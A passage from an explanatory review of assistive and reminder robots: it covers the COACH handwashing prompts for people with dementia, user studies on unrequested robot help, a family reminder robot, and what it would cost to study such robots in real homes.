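| One person, a new home each day, 5 days | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| Three people in turn, one home, 9 days | 0.439 | 0.239 | 0.426 | 0.431 |
| Three people in turn, three homes, 9 days | 0.344 | 0.206 | 0.322 | 0.349 |

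Learning people's traits made little difference when the robot helped one person, but when it had to tell three people apart, its success fell by at least 40% without that learning. Adapting to a new person was also harder than adapting to a new home. Experience with one person in four homes raised the robot's success in a fifth home from 0.269 to 0.465, while experience with three people raised its success with a fourth person only from 0.258 to 0.343.

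The similar results for real and simulated people suggest that the simulated intentions were not unusually easy to predict. But the real participants did not have a robot moving things around their kitchens. The test also scores each hour's intention separately, so it can't show whether a robot would notice that what someone is doing at eight conflicts with what they intend to do at nine.

### Handwashing prompts for people with dementia

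Researchers tested automatic prompts with real people long before these simulations. COACH guides people with dementia through washing their hands. Two earlier versions were tested with ten and four participants. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of the third version with six people in a washroom at a care facility in Toronto.

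A camera followed the person's hands and the towel. The system used these positions to estimate which of five steps the person had completed and how responsive the person was that day. It could then wait, give a short spoken prompt, give a more detailed one, add a video, or call a caregiver. The decision model was a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the model described earlier to situations where the system can't observe everything relevant to its decision.

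Each participant had up to 40 sessions over eight weeks, in alternating blocks with and without COACH. The five people with moderate dementia completed 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver's help when COACH was on, compared with 4.4 when it was off, an increase of 11%. Their interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session. The paper reports this reduction as 66% in its results but 60% in its abstract. The sixth participant, who had severe dementia, completed more steps alone with COACH but needed as much contact with the caregiver as without it.

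The study's design may explain part of the fall in interactions. The caregiver stayed and prompted as usual when COACH was off, but when it was on she waited in the hallway and came in only if the system called her or she thought it necessary. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes resumed by themselves after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. A third condition, with the caregiver in the hallway and COACH off, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the prompts and how much from leaving people alone.

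COACH's prompts were often wrong. It gave 147 correct prompts and 152 false alarms, and it missed 18 errors. Of the false alarms, 107 were prompts to use the soap, and more than half of those came after people had finished washing. The system's estimate drifted back to "hands not washed" while people were still drying their hands. Participants completed a step after only 30 of the 147 correct prompts. False alarms irritated and confused some participants, one of whom told the system to shut up.

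COACH still seems to have helped people who needed a little guidance, and video may have been part of the reason. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review, describes a related study with eight people in which video prompts worked better than sound alone. But COACH never had to infer the goal, because the caregiver had just asked the person to wash their hands. It had to judge progress and timing, which is much easier than inferring what Ana wants from her morning. The team planned trials in people's homes from 2009.

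### How people take unrequested help

A robot that intervenes less doesn't necessarily please more people. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 people prepared a patient's tray in a simulated hospital, once with each of two robots. The first robot followed them closely, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it when speaking. The second usually kept its distance and offered help only at certain points. People rated the first robot more intrusive, at 2.88 out of 5 against 1.91 for the second. Yet 14 people preferred the first, 15 preferred the second and three had no preference. Some who preferred the first said they liked having company in an unfamiliar place.

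The second robot averaged 26 utterances and the first averaged 28, so the difference in intrusiveness probably came more from following people and telling them where to look than from how much the robots talked.

Experience may affect how much initiative people want. Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, put 28 pairs in an escape room with a talking robot. Of the 14 pairs with a reactive robot, which answered only when someone used its name, 13 escaped. Of the 14 with a proactive robot, which joined in unprompted, 10 escaped, a difference that could be due to chance. People new to robots rated the proactive one as more competent, while those with experience of robots rated the reactive one as more intelligent. The study made many comparisons between small groups, so these patterns need to be tested again. *Pro²Assist* (2026) found something similar with smart glasses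 that guided 20 people through tasks. The guidance seemed minimally intrusive to 55% of them and too long or excessive to 20%, most of whom already knew the task.

People can feel in control of a robot without giving it commands if it times its help well. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that some participants felt in control of assistive robots that seemed to respond to what they were doing. One robot fed people and stayed still while they talked, which let them carry on a conversation. When it offered a bite too early, they felt less in control. Other participants felt in control only if they could give a deliberate signal.

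The best moment for a question also differs from person to person. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a household robot asked people where their belongings should go. One participant enjoyed chatting while tidying and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards, but others said questions during the task broke their flow. One wanted immediate questions only about objects without a fixed place. Another was unhappy when the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered.

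In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 working adults, and then another 571, to imagine preparing a client presentation. Unrequested help from an AI made people feel that their competence was in doubt, which made them less willing to accept help or use the AI again. Offering help and waiting for an answer was not significantly less threatening than helping automatically. This is a reason for caution about several of the calculations for Ana, which treat a question as a mild form of help.

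These were imagined scenes about professional skill, and forgetting the time may feel less personal. Still, if "Are you going in today?" makes Ana feel that the robot doubts her, the earlier penalty of one point for a question is too low. People can also dislike having to ask for help. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), hesitating to ask another person for help made the work and the experience worse, and 11 participants expected unprompted help from an imagined robot to be useful.

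Agreeing on the rules beforehand can reduce the awkwardness. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) asked 200 people when a robot coach should request permission to share their information. Of these, 99 wanted it to ask only in advance, 100 wanted it to ask both in advance and at the time, and one wanted it to ask only at the time. Ana might want to decide in advance whether her robot may mention her work in front of guests.

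### What people have tried at home

The closest example to the help Ana might want is a reminder robot that Xu and colleagues left with eight families for about four days. It gave 77 reminders, 49 after recognising a situation through its camera and 28 when someone checked its screen. Parents reported that children often took reminders better from the robot than from their parents, and families generally preferred the robot to give reminders unprompted rather than wait for someone to check the screen.

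The robot also made mistakes. It told a boy to limit his screen time while he was reading a book with a friend, and it gave a girl a reminder meant for her mother. The boy laughed, but an adult might find the same mistake less funny if it kept happening.

Another boy started using his tablet upstairs in his room instead of the living room, possibly to avoid the robot's reminders about screen time. A replay can't capture this kind of reaction. A robot learning from its own observations might conclude that he had cut down on screen time. In five of the eight families, something also changed the normal schedule during those few days, such as a sick child or dinners outdoors.

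Families chose the routines, times, places and triggers for Xu and colleagues' robot beforehand, and the robot did not infer anyone's long-term intentions. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* likewise recommends scheduled interactions over ad hoc use, because structured routines make a robot more predictable and keep people engaged.

The table lists the closest test with real people for each part of the process, from inference to offer.

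| Part of the process | Closest test with real people | In their own homes? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a routine | People acted out their days in Sun and colleagues' virtual apartment | No |
| Inferring the current goal | People steered Javdani and colleagues' robot arm with joysticks | No |
| Keeping a calibrated set of candidates | Robot arms sorted objects and asked questions | No |
| Noticing a conflict with a longer aim | None | No |
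| Choosing when to speak | COACH prompted people in a care facility | Only by rules that Xu and colleagues agreed with families |
| Giving the reminder | Eight families received reminders | Yes, for about four days |
| Learning from people's reactions | Six people typed choices in Ma and colleagues' simulation | No |

Patel and Chernova used simulations because long studies with real people are expensive and risky. Studies must run even longer when the mistakes are rare. Under the earlier assumptions, Ana means to leave, loses track of time and starts a stew on 1.8% of mornings. Observing eight households like hers for four mornings each would yield an average of 0.6 such cases. A study would need about 20 households for 11 working weeks to observe 20 cases, and some households would have to go without reminders to show whether the robot made any difference.
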